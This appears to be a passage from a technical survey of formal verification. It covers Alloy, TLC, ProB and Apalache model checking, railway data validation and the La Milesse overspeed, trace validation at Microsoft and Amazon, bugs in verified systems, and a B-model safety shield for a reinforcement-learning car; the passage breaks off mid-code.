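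By default, the search considers lists of up to ten states, so it misses any counterexample that needs eleven. The setting "1.. steps" removes this limit but requires a model checker, such as nuXmv, instead of a SAT solver. This works because three users, three groups and three files have only finitely many states. If such a check finds no counterexample, the assertion holds for runs of any length, but only for up to three objects of each kind. Cristiá and colleagues identify this limit on set size as a key difference between Alloy and {log}.

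### A bug in the Chapel compiler

The programme of ABZ (2026), a conference on Alloy, B, Event-B and related languages, includes Alloy models of identity disclosure, healthcare computer networks and an interface in O-RAN mobile networks. An engineer's account from 2025 shows in more detail how a bounded search for counterexamples can find an error in working software.

Daniel Fedorin works at HPE on the compiler for Chapel, a parallel programming language. When a program mentions a name, the compiler searches several scopes (regions of the program) to find what the name refers to. It may search the same scope more than once, for instance for methods and then for everything else, so it records what earlier searches covered to avoid repeating work. In *Using Formal Methods to Discover a Bug in the Chapel Compiler*, Fedorin (2025) describes this part of the code as very hard to think through.

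The compiler describes each search by a set of flags, such as "public symbols only" or "methods and fields only". After another search of the same region, it keeps only the flags common to both searches. A comment in the code called this record an approximation. All the language tests passed, and nobody knew of a case where the approximation caused trouble.

Fedorin had little experience with Alloy. He modelled the flags as sets and the compiler's record as a variable that changes after every search. Where the C++ code had a condition, he let the model take either branch. Then he used a run command to look for a sequence of searches after which the compiler would skip a symbol it had not yet looked for. The command in his slides sets no scope, so Alloy's default of three objects for each signature applies.

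Alloy found such a sequence:

1. The compiler searches a region for public symbols.
2. It searches the same region for methods and fields.
3. It searches the region for any symbol at all.

The search for public symbols and the search for methods and fields have no flag in common, so the record ends up empty. An empty set of flags represents an unrestricted search, so the compiler skips the third search as if it had already covered everything, although it has never searched for private variables.

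So far this was true only of the model, which allowed any combination of flags that the code seemed to permit. Fedorin still had to find out whether a real program could trigger the three searches in that order. After some effort, he wrote one with several nested modules that import each other, and the production compiler failed to find a private variable named x in it. He considered the combination unlikely in practice, but fixed the bug.

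## Exploring states and checking data with ProB and TLC

TLC and ProB are explicit-state model checkers, which run a specification in every possible way and record the states they visit. Yuan Yu wrote TLC in 1999, and engineers soon used it to find errors in the protocol that kept the memory caches of a Compaq multiprocessor consistent. ProB can also check fixed data with no operations to run, such as the speed limits on a railway line.

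### The search, step by step

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Compute every initial state. Put each one in a store of visited states and in a queue.
2. Take a state from the queue and test the invariant. If it fails, stop and print the trace, the sequence of steps that led there.
3. Find every operation that can happen in this state, with every choice of inputs, and compute the resulting states. If no operation can happen, report a deadlock.
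4. Add each resulting state to the store and the queue, unless the store already contains it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the Event-B version of the birthday book, adding a birthday requires n ∉ known. If there are only two names and two dates, a search from the empty book can first add Alice or Bob with either date, which gives four new states. From each of these, it can add the other person with either date. These eight steps lead to only four new states, because adding Alice and then Bob produces the same book as adding Bob and then Alice. The search ends after nine states and twelve steps.

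Without the condition n ∉ known, the search finds a book with two dates for Alice after two steps, and the trace shows both.

Such a trace always begins in an initial state, so the system can reach every state in it. The search therefore doesn't need the extra invariant that {log} needed to prove that Birthday is a function.

To save memory, TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already visited and may miss an error in that state or in states reached through it. Vu notes that such collisions can produce wrong results but are rare. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any collision among a million states is about one in 37 million.

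### How fast the states multiply

In a correct birthday book, each name has either no date or one of d dates, so n names give (d + 1)ⁿ states. The last column of the table is based on a million states per second, roughly TLC's speed in Vu's measurements on a model that only counts up and down.

| Names | Dates | States | Time at a million states per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | Under a second |
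| 5 | 5 | 7,776 | Under a second |
| 3 | 366 | 49,430,863 | 49 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 25,937,424,601 | 7 hours |
| 10 | 366 | about 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Over a trillion years |

This growth is called state explosion. A faster computer barely helps, because with 366 dates each additional name multiplies the number of states by 367.

Making the model smaller helps much more. The birthday book's invariants don't depend on which date is which, so two or three dates exercise the same logic as 366. The names are interchangeable too, and if the user declares this, TLC merges states that differ only in which name is which. With ten names and ten dates, that leaves 184,756 states to explore instead of 26 billion. Merging states can hide a counterexample when TLC checks that something eventually happens, so users should switch it off for those checks.

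A search that finishes without finding an error covers runs of any length, but only for the instance checked. The result for two names and two dates doesn't cover a book with three names.

The order in which a tool searches states determines what an interrupted search proves. TLC normally works breadth-first, checking all states one step from the start before those two steps away. If a user stops it while it is adding the fifth person, it has already checked every book with up to four people. ProB by default mixes breadth-first with depth-first search, which follows one run as far as possible. This mix can find a deep error sooner, but an interrupted search covers only the states it happened to visit.

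### Solving instead of enumerating

Step 3 of the algorithm can be slow even when there are few states. An operation may require values that satisfy a complicated condition, and trying all combinations can take longer than the rest of the search.

ProB has a constraint solver that reduces the need for enumeration. One example is the puzzle of placing four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard, one in each column, so that none attacks another. If the first queen is in row 2, the second can only be in row 4, since rows 1, 2 and 3 are under attack. That leaves row 1 for the third queen and row 3 for the fourth. One guess therefore determines the other three positions, whereas plain enumeration goes through up to 256 arrangements.

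ProB can also use its constraint solver to find values that satisfy Inv ∧ Op ∧ ¬Inv′ without exploring any states. This can expose an error that is thousands of steps from the start. As with {log}, though, the state before the operation may be unreachable.

Apalache is a symbolic model checker for TLA+. Instead of building states one at a time, it describes all runs of a given length in one formula and passes it to the SMT solver Z3. For runs of k steps, the formula is

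Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Inv(sₖ)

where s₀ to sₖ are the states of the run and Next is the next-state relation. If the formula is unsatisfiable for every length up to k, no run of at most k steps breaks the invariant. Dates in the birthday book could be arbitrary integers here, while TLC needs a finite set of them.

Apalache can also check an inductive invariant, Inv. The user first checks that the initial states satisfy Inv, then replaces Init with Inv and sets k to 1. The two checks cover runs of any length, but the sets in the specification must still be bounded in size.

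### Deadlock and fairness

The Event-B birthday book satisfies its invariants but has a deadlock. Once both people have a date, which is the case in four of the nine states, no event can happen. This deadlock is harmless because the book is full, but in a network protocol a deadlock could mean that two computers are waiting for each other forever.

Adding the query remind, which can always happen, would remove the deadlock without making room for anybody. A specification with such an event never deadlocks, so the deadlock check can no longer detect when no useful event can happen. Detecting that requires a temporal property.

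Vu illustrates such a property with a B model of a pedestrian crossing controller. The cars' light goes from red through red-and-yellow to green, then through yellow back to red. The pedestrians' light is red or green. Each light may leave red only while the other is red, and the invariant is that at least one light is red. The model has five reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them.

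Suppose the author also wants the cars to get a green light again and again. This requirement fails because the pedestrians' light can alternate between green and red forever while the cars wait. The counterexample is a loop of two states, and no invariant can rule it out, since both states are safe.

To exclude this run, the author adds a fairness condition. There are two common kinds:

- Weak fairness: if an operation can happen continuously from some point on, it eventually does.
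- Strong fairness: if an operation can happen again and again, even with interruptions, it eventually does.

The operation that starts the cars' sequence needs strong fairness. The cars' light can leave red only while the pedestrians' light is red, so every green phase for pedestrians disables the operation, and weak fairness isn't enough to guarantee that it ever occurs. Weak fairness is enough for the remaining steps of the cars' light and for the pedestrians' return to red. TLA+ needs those conditions as well, because it always allows steps in which nothing changes, and a run could otherwise stay in one state forever.

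Fairness is an assumption about the real controller. If its programmer always gives waiting pedestrians priority, strong fairness doesn't hold, and the cars may wait all day even though the check succeeded. The author should therefore give the programmer the fairness conditions as requirements.

TLC and ProB can both check temporal properties. B2Program, a code generator from Vu's group, produces a separate model checker for each B model, but these checkers cover only invariants and deadlocks.

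### Measured run times

Vu compared the three tools on eleven B models, using a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro processor. The table gives median times in seconds for six of the models, using one thread and excluding startup and compilation time.

| Model | States | ProB | TLC | B2Program (Java) | B2Program (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1,000,001 | 73 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Landing gear | 131,328 | 25 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
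| Train routes | 672,174 | 391 | 196 | 41 | 36 |
| Train control | 1,636,546 | 1,095 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| Insertion sort | 500,501 | 188 | 1,029 | 53 | 136 |
| Four queens | 4 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 74 | 9.5 |

B2Program is often faster than ProB and TLC, largely because it compiles the model while they interpret it. ProB is faster on the queens problem because it can deduce what B2Program has to enumerate. TLC isn't always faster than ProB either, and insertion sort is one exception.

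For these figures, ProB and B2Program used operation reuse, which stores an operation's effect for given values of the variables it reads and looks it up when another state has the same values. This reduced the Java time on the train routes from 796 to 41 seconds. On train control, it raised the time from 7 to 23 seconds because storing the results took longer than computing them again. The C++ version also used 7.7 gigabytes of memory for train control, compared with 0.7 for TLC.

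Compile time matters while the model is still changing. Compiling the landing gear model to C++ takes about 13 seconds and saves one second compared with Java. More threads help some tools more than others. With eight threads, TLC needed 37 seconds for the train routes and the Java version needed 14, but the C++ version slowed from 36 seconds to 51.

The comparison is limited because Vu works on B2Program, TLC ran automatic translations from B rather than specifications written for it, and ProB's underlying Prolog system lacked its usual just-in-time compiler on this processor. An engineer choosing a tool would do better to time a small version of their own model.

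### Checking a fixed dataset

Software for a railway line often consists of a general program and a large set of data about that line. Even a correct program can send trains wrong instructions if the data is wrong. Data validation checks such data against rules. The data doesn't change during the check, so there is only one state and no state explosion.

The European Train Control System, ETCS, relies on balises, devices fixed between the rails that send messages to passing trains. Balises belong to groups, and two balises of the same group must be at least 5 metres apart. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe how the French company CLEARSY checks this rule on the track data of a railway simulator. It can be written as follows, where pos is the distance in metres from the start of an edge, a stretch of track between two junctions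 or other nodes:

```
for all balises a and b:
    a ≠ b ∧ group(a) = group(b) ∧ edge(a) = edge(b)
          ∧ pos(a) ≤ pos(b)
    ⇒ pos(b) − pos(a) ≥ 5
```

The condition pos(a) ≤ pos(b) avoids checking most pairs twice. With < instead, two balises recorded at the same position would not satisfy the condition in either order, so the check would miss the worst possible violation.

Suppose group G1 has three balises on one edge, at 120, 123.5 and 130 metres, and a balise of group G2 is at 131 metres. The solver checks one obligation for each pair that meets the conditions:

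| Pair | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 123.5 | 3.5 m | Violation |
| 120 and 130 | 10 m | Correct |
| 123.5 and 130 | 6.5 m | Correct |

The balise at 131 metres is only 1 metre from its neighbour but belongs to another group, so the rule doesn't apply. A group of k balises on one edge gives k(k − 1)/2 obligations. ETCS allows at most eight balises in a group, so each group gives no more than 28 obligations, and the work grows in proportion to the number of groups.

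CLEARSY's Data Solver, which uses ProB as its constraint solver, takes about seven seconds to check the rule on a database the size of the simulator's demonstration scenarios. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the rule's 5-metre limit is written as 500. Writing 5 would check for a gap of 5 centimetres instead. Some early drafts of the distance rules contained unscaled values.

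The rule also misses some violations. If two balises of one group are on different edges, each 1 metre from the junction between them, they are 2 metres apart, but the rule does not compare them. Lecomte and Germain list distance checks across edges among the rules still to be written.

CLEARSY tested 42 rules, drafted by a language model and subject to human review, on a dataset with deliberate errors. The run took about five minutes:

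| Result | Rules | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 28 | The data satisfies the rule |
| KO | 7 | The solver found a violation, in each case a deliberate one |
| NONE | 7 | The dataset contains nothing to which the rule applies |

Without the third result, a rule about cable loops would pass vacuously on a line that has no loops, as in the proofs described earlier. The seven violations show that the rules can find errors, but not that they found every error in the dataset.

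A larger gap is that only 43 of the 147 rules Lecomte and Germain extracted from four ETCS specifications can be checked with the track data alone. The others concern matters such as how messages are encoded or how the equipment on the train reacts. CLEARSY had formalised 22 of the 43, so even data that passed all 22 checks would have been tested against only 15% of the 147 rules.

### The overspeed at La Milesse

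On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes changed tracks near La Milesse to avoid a stopped train ahead. It went through the turnout at 165 km/h, although the limit was 100 km/h. The driver had obeyed the signalling system, which displayed a limit of 170 km/h. The driver felt a strong movement in the suspension and a barman at the rear of the train lost his balance, but nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

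BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), the official French investigation, traces the error to manual data entry. An employee of the signalling supplier, now Hitachi Rail STS, spent a month copying data for the line from paper plans into a file. The plans listed 100 for this turnout, but the employee typed 170, the usual value on French high-speed lines.

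Several checks followed, and none of them caught the mistake:

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Two people compared the file with the plans | Both overlooked the wrong value |
| A subcontractor checked the generated configuration | The reference was the file that contained the error |
| Software checked the final data | The reference was the configuration from the previous step |
| Engineers tested the equipment in simulation | They checked that it sent the stored speed, not that the speed was correct |
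| Test trains ran on the line | None used this turnout under ETCS at normal operating speed |

The first two people were not careless. They and a third colleague, working in pairs, found more than 30 errors in the data for the same control centre. One checker even corrected the same mistake, 170 instead of 100, at a similar turnout nearby, but the team had no procedure for sharing such findings.

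A formal rule could have caught the error, provided it used the right data. For every route r and every turnout t where r leaves the straight track, the rule would be

speed(r, t) ≤ limit(type(t))

The turnout at La Milesse was of a type built for 100 km/h, so the obligation would have been 170 ≤ 100, which is false. The turnout type has to come from the plans or another independent source. A proof that the final data matched the typed file would have succeeded, because both contained 170. A proof that every speed is positive, which is one of CLEARSY's 42 rules, would also have succeeded.

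BEA-TT concluded that the volume of data had become too large to validate without algorithms. It recommended that Hitachi Rail STS study using formal methods to demonstrate the safety of its signalling systems, and invited other suppliers to do the same. Hitachi replied that it would look into this in its next projects, some of which already included formal proof. *Suivi des actions mises en œuvre par les acteurs du système ferroviaire*, a progress report by EPSF, the French railway safety authority, still listed the recommendation as open at the end of 2025. The authority had received no news of progress since October 2021 and planned to send one last reminder in 2026 before closing the file.

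## Connecting the specification to the running system

The proofs and searches described so far concern specifications, so they would not detect the error if the programmer of the real birthday book forgot to check whether a name is already there. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing company, reports that colleagues who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design, and that the engineers answer "we do not know".

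Four techniques narrow this gap:

| Link | What success establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The most detailed model does only what the specification allows | The translation into code, and assumptions about sensors, networks and hardware |
| Code generation | The code follows the model, if the generator is correct | Memory use, and handwritten code around the generated part |
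| Tests derived from the specification | The program gives the right results for the chosen inputs | The results for all other inputs |
| Trace validation | The recorded runs match runs of the specification | Unrecorded runs, and values missing from the records |

### From sets to integers in B

In an example from Le Rail (2021), a French railway magazine, a train must brake if it enters a forbidden zone. The abstract model represents the train and the zone by the sets of positions they cover. The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when":

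position_train ∩ forbidden_zone ≠ {} ⇔ emergency_brake = TRUE

The refined model replaces the sets with integers. If the train covers the positions from a to b and the zone those from c to d, the left-hand side becomes

a ≤ d ∧ c ≤ b

The two conditions agree only if a ≤ b and c ≤ d. Suppose somebody records a zone that begins at 160 and ends at 150. This zone is empty as a set of positions, so no train can enter it. But a train that covers 100 to 200 satisfies both comparisons and would brake for no reason. The refinement proof fails until the author adds the missing invariant.

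The last model in the chain uses only B0, a part of B simple enough for a tool to translate directly into a language such as Ada or C. Engineers once wrote all the refinements by hand, but for New York's Canarsie Line a tool derived 75% of the concrete model. If a refinement tool makes a mistake, a refinement obligation should fail. The obligations don't cover the final translation from B0, so they would not reveal a mistake there.

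The proof also assumes that position_train is the train's true position. If a sensor reports a position 20 metres behind the true one, the software can satisfy every proof obligation and still brake too late.

### Generating the code

Generators exist for other languages too. For example, the PGo compiler turns a TLA+ specification into a Go program. If the generator is correct, the generated part contains no coding mistakes, but this approach suits new projects best. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft platform that already had 63,000 lines of C++, which its developers did not want to rewrite just to verify it.

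A generator can also preserve a model's logic and still produce a program that crashes. The developers of Verdi, a research system that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, proved its core in Coq and generated OCaml code from it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in Verdi and two other verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). One generated function in Verdi collects the log entries that a slow server has missed, calling itself for each entry. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover, and crashed the leading server.

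A {log} specification already runs as a slow prototype, but somebody still has to write the finished program in another language and test it.

### Deriving tests for addBirthday

{log} can produce those tests with the Test Template Framework, a method that Stocks and Carrington published for Z in 1996. The framework divides the possible inputs and starting states into classes and picks one test from each. Cristiá and colleagues apply it to addBirthday.

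The first step splits the operation at its "or" into one class where N ∉ Known and another where N ∈ Known. A tester could stop there, with one test for adding a person and one for the error case.

The second step looks more closely at the union Known ∪ {N}. The framework has a standard partition for the union of two sets, with eight classes that depend on whether the sets are empty and how they overlap. Its purpose is to exercise the code behind the operator, which may be complicated. Within the class N ∉ Known, most of the eight are impossible:

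| Class | Possible when N ∉ Known? |
|---|---|
| Both sets are empty | No, {N} contains N |
| Only Known is empty | Yes |
| Only {N} is empty | No, {N} contains N |
| Neither is empty, and they share nothing | Yes |
| Known is not empty and is a proper subset of {N} | No, the only proper subset of {N} is empty |
| {N} is a proper subset of Known | No, N would be in Known |
| The sets are equal | No, N would be in Known |
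| They overlap, but neither contains the other | No, N is all they could share |

In the third step, {log} proves that six of these classes are unsatisfiable and removes them. In the fourth, it finds concrete values for the remaining two and for the error case. With names in place of {log}'s constants, the tests are:

| Known before | Name to add | Result that the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
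| {} | Alice | The book contains Alice |
| {Bob} | Alice | The book contains Alice and Bob |
| {Alice} | Alice | Nothing changes |

{log} generates only the first two columns. The tester can get the third by running the specification on the same values.

No test class mentions dates, so the tester chooses them, and a careless choice can hide a fault. Suppose the program wrongly replaces the date of a name already in the book. The third test still passes if Alice's date in the book and the new date are both 24 May, but it fails, as it should, if the new date is 5 November.

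Cristiá and colleagues also apply the partition to the second union in the operation, Birthday ∪ {(N, D)}, and get nine tests with more detail, but seven of them start from states that violate dom(Birthday) = Known. One has an empty Known and two birthdays on record. A program that stores a single list of names and dates cannot be in that state. Adding the invariant to every class makes six of the nine classes unsatisfiable, and the other three yield usable tests.

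A program can pass all three tests and still be wrong if it compares a new name only with the most recent entry. It detects that Alice is already in the book when hers is the only entry, but not when Bob's entry follows hers. None of the tests starts with two people in the book, so the tester would have to add one that does.

A specification can also supply the expected results for test inputs that come from another source. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how Amazon did this for Cedar, a language for access rules. The developers wrote one implementation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved security properties of it. They then compared its answers with those of the production version, written in Rust. This exposes differences between the two versions but not mistakes they share.

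### Comparing recorded runs with the specification

Trace validation starts from what a program actually did. Suppose the birthday program writes a line to a log after each addition, with the number of entries in the book:

| Logged event | Entries in the log | Entries in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Add Alice, 24 May | 1 | 1 |
| Add Bob, 5 November | 2 | 2 |
| Add Alice, 5 November | 3 | 2 |

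No run of the specification matches the third line, so the check fails. A program that replaced Alice's old date would log 2 and pass, although the specification also forbids replacing the date. The check would catch this error only if the log included the dates.

Howard and colleagues used trace validation on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the platform behind Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger. CCF keeps copies of a list of transactions on several servers. A leader sends new entries to the other servers, called followers, and an entry becomes committed, or permanent, only after a majority of servers have it. If the leader fails, the others elect a new one. The developers had adapted the protocol from Raft, a well-known method for this task, but had changed it so much that they were running an unproven algorithm.

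The developers added 15 log statements to the code, active only in test versions. They then wrote a TLA+ specification in which a step can happen only if it fits the next line of the log, and had TLC search for a run that fits all the lines. One such run is enough, so TLC can search depth-first instead of listing every possible run. For the specification of what clients can observe, this cut the time from about an hour to less than a second.

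The specification and the code did not always divide the work into the same steps. When a message announced a new leader's term, the code updated the term and processed the message in one step, while the specification took two. The developers combined the two steps for the comparison. Lost messages were not logged, so the developers allowed for message loss at any point in the specification. Such allowances are necessary, but they make it easier for a faulty run to match the specification.

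A failed match can come from an error in the logging, the mapping between code and specification, the specification itself, or the code. To find the error, the developers usually took the longest partial match and examined the log line where it stopped.

The whole effort, which also included model checking and random simulation of the specification, exposed six serious bugs:

| Bug | How it came to light |
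|---|---|
| During a change of servers, the election rule counted the votes of the old and new groups together | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier term too soon | Comparing the code with the specification by hand |
| A rejected message could lead the leader to commit entries wrongly | Trace validation, then simulation |
| A follower could delete committed entries | Investigating traces that failed validation |
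| A follower could confirm entries without checking that they matched the leader's | Trace validation during work on the previous bug |
| A server could retire too early and leave the others unable to continue | Simulation, after the developers had brought the specification closer to the code |

The first one matters when, for example, servers 3, 4 and 5 are replacing servers 1, 2 and 3. During the change, a new leader needs a majority in each group. CCF required only a majority of all five, so servers 3, 4 and 5 could elect a leader with a single vote from the old group. If servers 1 and 2 had not received notice of the change, they could elect another leader at the same time. This had never happened in operation because the operators changed one server at a time, which makes two separate majorities impossible.

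The third bug shows how the methods depend on each other. The leader records how far each follower's list agrees with its own. In the specification, this number stayed the same after a rejected message, but in the code it could go down. Trace validation revealed the difference but not whether it was harmful. The developers changed one line of the specification to match the code, and simulation then found a 34-state run that broke a main safety property. They turned this run into a 150-line test, which confirmed the bug in the real program.

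Ordinary tests had already triggered the fourth bug, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. A faulty repair of the second bug also passed every test and went into the code. Simulation exposed it months later, after trace validation had forced the developers to describe the relevant data accurately.

The developers fixed all six bugs before any customer reported a problem. CCF now runs these checks automatically as the code changes. They cover the consensus code, where mistakes are hardest to see, but that code is only 2,174 lines, about 3% of the platform.

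### Paris Métro line 14 and Tokeneer

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains and safety software developed in B. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that the software had 1,150 components with about 115,000 lines of B. These produced 27,800 proof obligations, and the engineers proved all of them. The Ada code was 150,000 lines including the data. Slides from Atelier B (2001) put the safety-critical code at 86,000 lines.

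Promoters of the method report that nobody found a bug in this software after the proofs were complete, either during validation, in tests on the line or in operation. The safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2009. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims that the software has been reliable for more than 25 years. It also quotes an official of RATP, the Paris transport operator, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

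The record is impressive, even though CLEARSY sells services around B and develops its main tool. But proof was combined with other safeguards. The manufacturer, Matra, dropped separate unit and integration tests but kept the tests of complete functions. RATP then validated the software again with different methods. Its engineers built their own models of the safety functions, derived tests from them and ran them on the real equipment connected to a simulator of its surroundings. They also checked the data separately from the program, which matters because a mistake like the one at La Milesse would leave every proof about the program valid.

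The Tokeneer identity station controls entry to a secure area. The US National Security Agency commissioned it from the British company Praxis to show that developing secure software rigorously was affordable. Praxis specified it in Z and wrote the program in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proving properties of code. In a case study that Cristiá and colleagues refer to, Cristiá and Rossi later translated the Z specification into {log} and verified it automatically. This produced a verified prototype but did not check the SPARK program, so confidence in that program still depends on Praxis's proofs and tests.

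### Amazon's experience

By 2015, seven teams at Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. One was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already written informal proofs and tested the code extensively with simulated network failures, but TLC still found a bug in the design that could lose data. The bug had gone unnoticed in design reviews, code reviews and tests, and the shortest run that led to it had 35 steps.

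This work concerned designs and left open whether the code matched them. Amazon built a tool called PObserve in 2023 to address that question. It compares logs from tests and live systems with a specification in P, a language that describes a system as state machines exchanging messages. Brooker and Desai explain that Amazon adopted P because many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn. The 2015 account had reported that engineers got useful results from TLA+ after two to three weeks, but some of those early users were keen enough to learn it in their own time.

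Modelling has helped engineers at Amazon find optimisations as well as bugs. While modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines, engineers saw that they could cut the exchange from two network round trips to one and a half without losing any safety property. Engineers had been reluctant to attempt such changes without a model to check them on.

These specifications don't cover some failures. When a server slows down, its clients may stop waiting and resend their requests, which slows it further. The system breaks no safety rule and may still make progress, but customers cannot use it. In October 2025, a race condition (an error that depends on the order of events) caused a major outage. The error was in the software that manages Amazon's DNS records, which translate service names into network addresses. Outsiders don't know enough about that software to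 say whether a specification would have exposed the error.

Brooker and Desai give no totals for bugs found or money spent, so readers can't calculate the return on the work. Their account does show that a large company considers the work worthwhile.

### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca and colleagues examined code in which the link to the specification was itself a proof. Besides Verdi, they studied IronFleet and Chapar, which also coordinate several servers. The developers had used Dafny or Coq rather than the languages covered here, but they faced the same boundary between proved and unproved parts. The search turned up 16 bugs:

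| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between the verified code and its surroundings | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the 11 bugs came from false assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi, for instance, was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, so the server crashed when it tried to read a partial request. Chapar was built on the assumption that the network was reliable, but it used a type of message that can arrive twice or not at all. The proofs were valid, but they relied on assumptions that real networks did not meet.

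To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that filters out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. If a client sent a request to add one to a counter and the network duplicated the message, the counter could go up by two. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug because, in their view, the specification had never ruled it out. The other specification bug was an assertion in a Chapar client that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

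The build tool had stopped reading after the line that reported no errors, so it missed the next line, which showed that the prover had crashed. It would therefore have accepted any program. None of the serious tool bugs was in the part that carries out proofs.

Simple tests can expose many of these problems. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that duplicate messages, interrupt disk operations and feed false claims to the verifier. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Anyone who relies on a verified system can do something similar by listing the proof's assumptions and trying to violate each one.

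Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but none of the 16 bugs they found was in the protocols that the developers had verified. The length and focus of the search are better evidence that the proofs kept out protocol bugs than a comparison with unverified systems is. In a sample of 555 bugs from four widely used systems without such proofs, 12 were in the protocols, and at that rate a sample of 16 bugs would most likely contain no protocol bug anyway.

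Writing the code for a verified design by hand allows more kinds of mistake. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* (2026) describes errors in programs based on Raft, although Raft has a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in such findings, but CCF's second bug is an error of this kind. CCF's programmers left out a check that the published account of Raft explains.

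### Effort and missing comparisons

The reported costs cover different kinds of work:

| Work | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Line 14, interactive proofs | 7.1 person-months | No bugs found after the proofs |
| DynamoDB, learning TLA+ and writing the specification | A couple of weeks | One bug that could lose data |
| CCF's consensus protocol, trace validation | About two engineer-months | Three of the six bugs |
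| CCF's guarantees to clients, trace validation | About one engineer-week | No bugs in the code reported |

The figure for line 14 comes from *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list about system safety. The provers handled most obligations automatically and left 8.1% to people, which is about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 15 per working day. The figure excludes the time spent writing 115,000 lines of B, which was probably much longer.

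The two months spent on CCF included improvements to TLC that other projects can now use. The second application took only a week, partly because those improvements were already made, and also because the specification for clients was much simpler and the developers had experience by then.

On the same mailing list, Derek Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He thought the useful question was which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. None of these projects included the comparison needed to answer it. For example, nobody built a second version of line 14 without B and put the savings into testing. At CCF, developers first noticed many of the bugs while writing the specification and reading the code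 closely, so two months of careful review might have found some of them without TLA+.

One episode at Amazon comes closer to a comparison. A bug in an algorithm had passed several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning it and specifying the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. TLC also showed that the team's fix, which had already been reviewed, did not work. The engineer knew the algorithm had a bug, which may have influenced the specification, but nobody had known that the fix was faulty.

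## Verifying autonomous systems with learned components

Nobody can specify a neural network the way Spivey specified the birthday book, because no requirement states what any of the network's weights should be. A network is a large formula, and its weights are the thousands or millions of numbers in it that a training program adjusts until the network performs well. The networks in the highway experiment below have two hidden layers of 256 units each, with 65,536 weights between those two layers alone.

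Set-based solvers are also badly suited to a network's arithmetic. {log} and Alloy work with integers, and Rodin supports real numbers only through an extension. Even a solver that handled real numbers could not prove that a network correctly finds railway signals in camera images, because nobody has a formula over pixels that defines a stop signal.

Engineers therefore specify what surrounds the network:

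- the actions that the system may take in each state
- the controller that carries out the network's choice or overrides it
- the assumptions about sensors, brakes and other road users

Such a specification models the network as an operation that may return any permitted value. A proof about the specification then holds whatever the network has learned, as long as the assumptions are true.

### Operation guards as a safety shield

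A safety shield is a component that restricts a running system to actions its rules classify as safe. Vu, working with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel, used a B model and ProB to build one for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Once a second, a neural network chooses one of five actions for the car: FASTER, SLOWER, IDLE (keep going), LANE_LEFT or LANE_RIGHT. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The trained decision-maker is called an agent.

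Each decision goes through these steps:

1. The simulator reports the positions and speeds of the vehicles.
2. ProB copies them into the state of the B model and checks that the previous action had the effect the model expects.
3. ProB evaluates the guard of each of the five operations.
4. It sends the agent a list of the operations whose guards hold.
5. The agent picks the action on the list with the highest estimated long-term reward.
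6. The simulated car carries out the action.
7. The simulator computes the new situation and the reward.

Here ProB only evaluates guards in the current state, which is much less work than searching for reachable states, as it does in model checking. If the agent's first choice is to accelerate but FASTER isn't on the list, it has to take its next-best choice.

The guards are the safety rules:

| Action | The shield forbids it if |
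|---|---|
| FASTER | the vehicle ahead is less than 40 m away |
| IDLE | the vehicle ahead is less than 30 m away |
| LANE_LEFT | a vehicle further left is within 10 m in either direction, or 10 to 30 m ahead and slower, or 10 to 20 m behind and faster |
| LANE_RIGHT | the same holds for a vehicle further right |
| SLOWER | the vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away and the shield allows a lane change |

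In B, the operation FASTER looks like this, with most of its effects left out:

```
FASTER =
  PRE ¬(∃v. v ∈ PresentVehicles \ {EgoVehicle} ∧
        VehiclesX(v) > 0.0 ∧ VehiclesX(v) < 45.0 ∧
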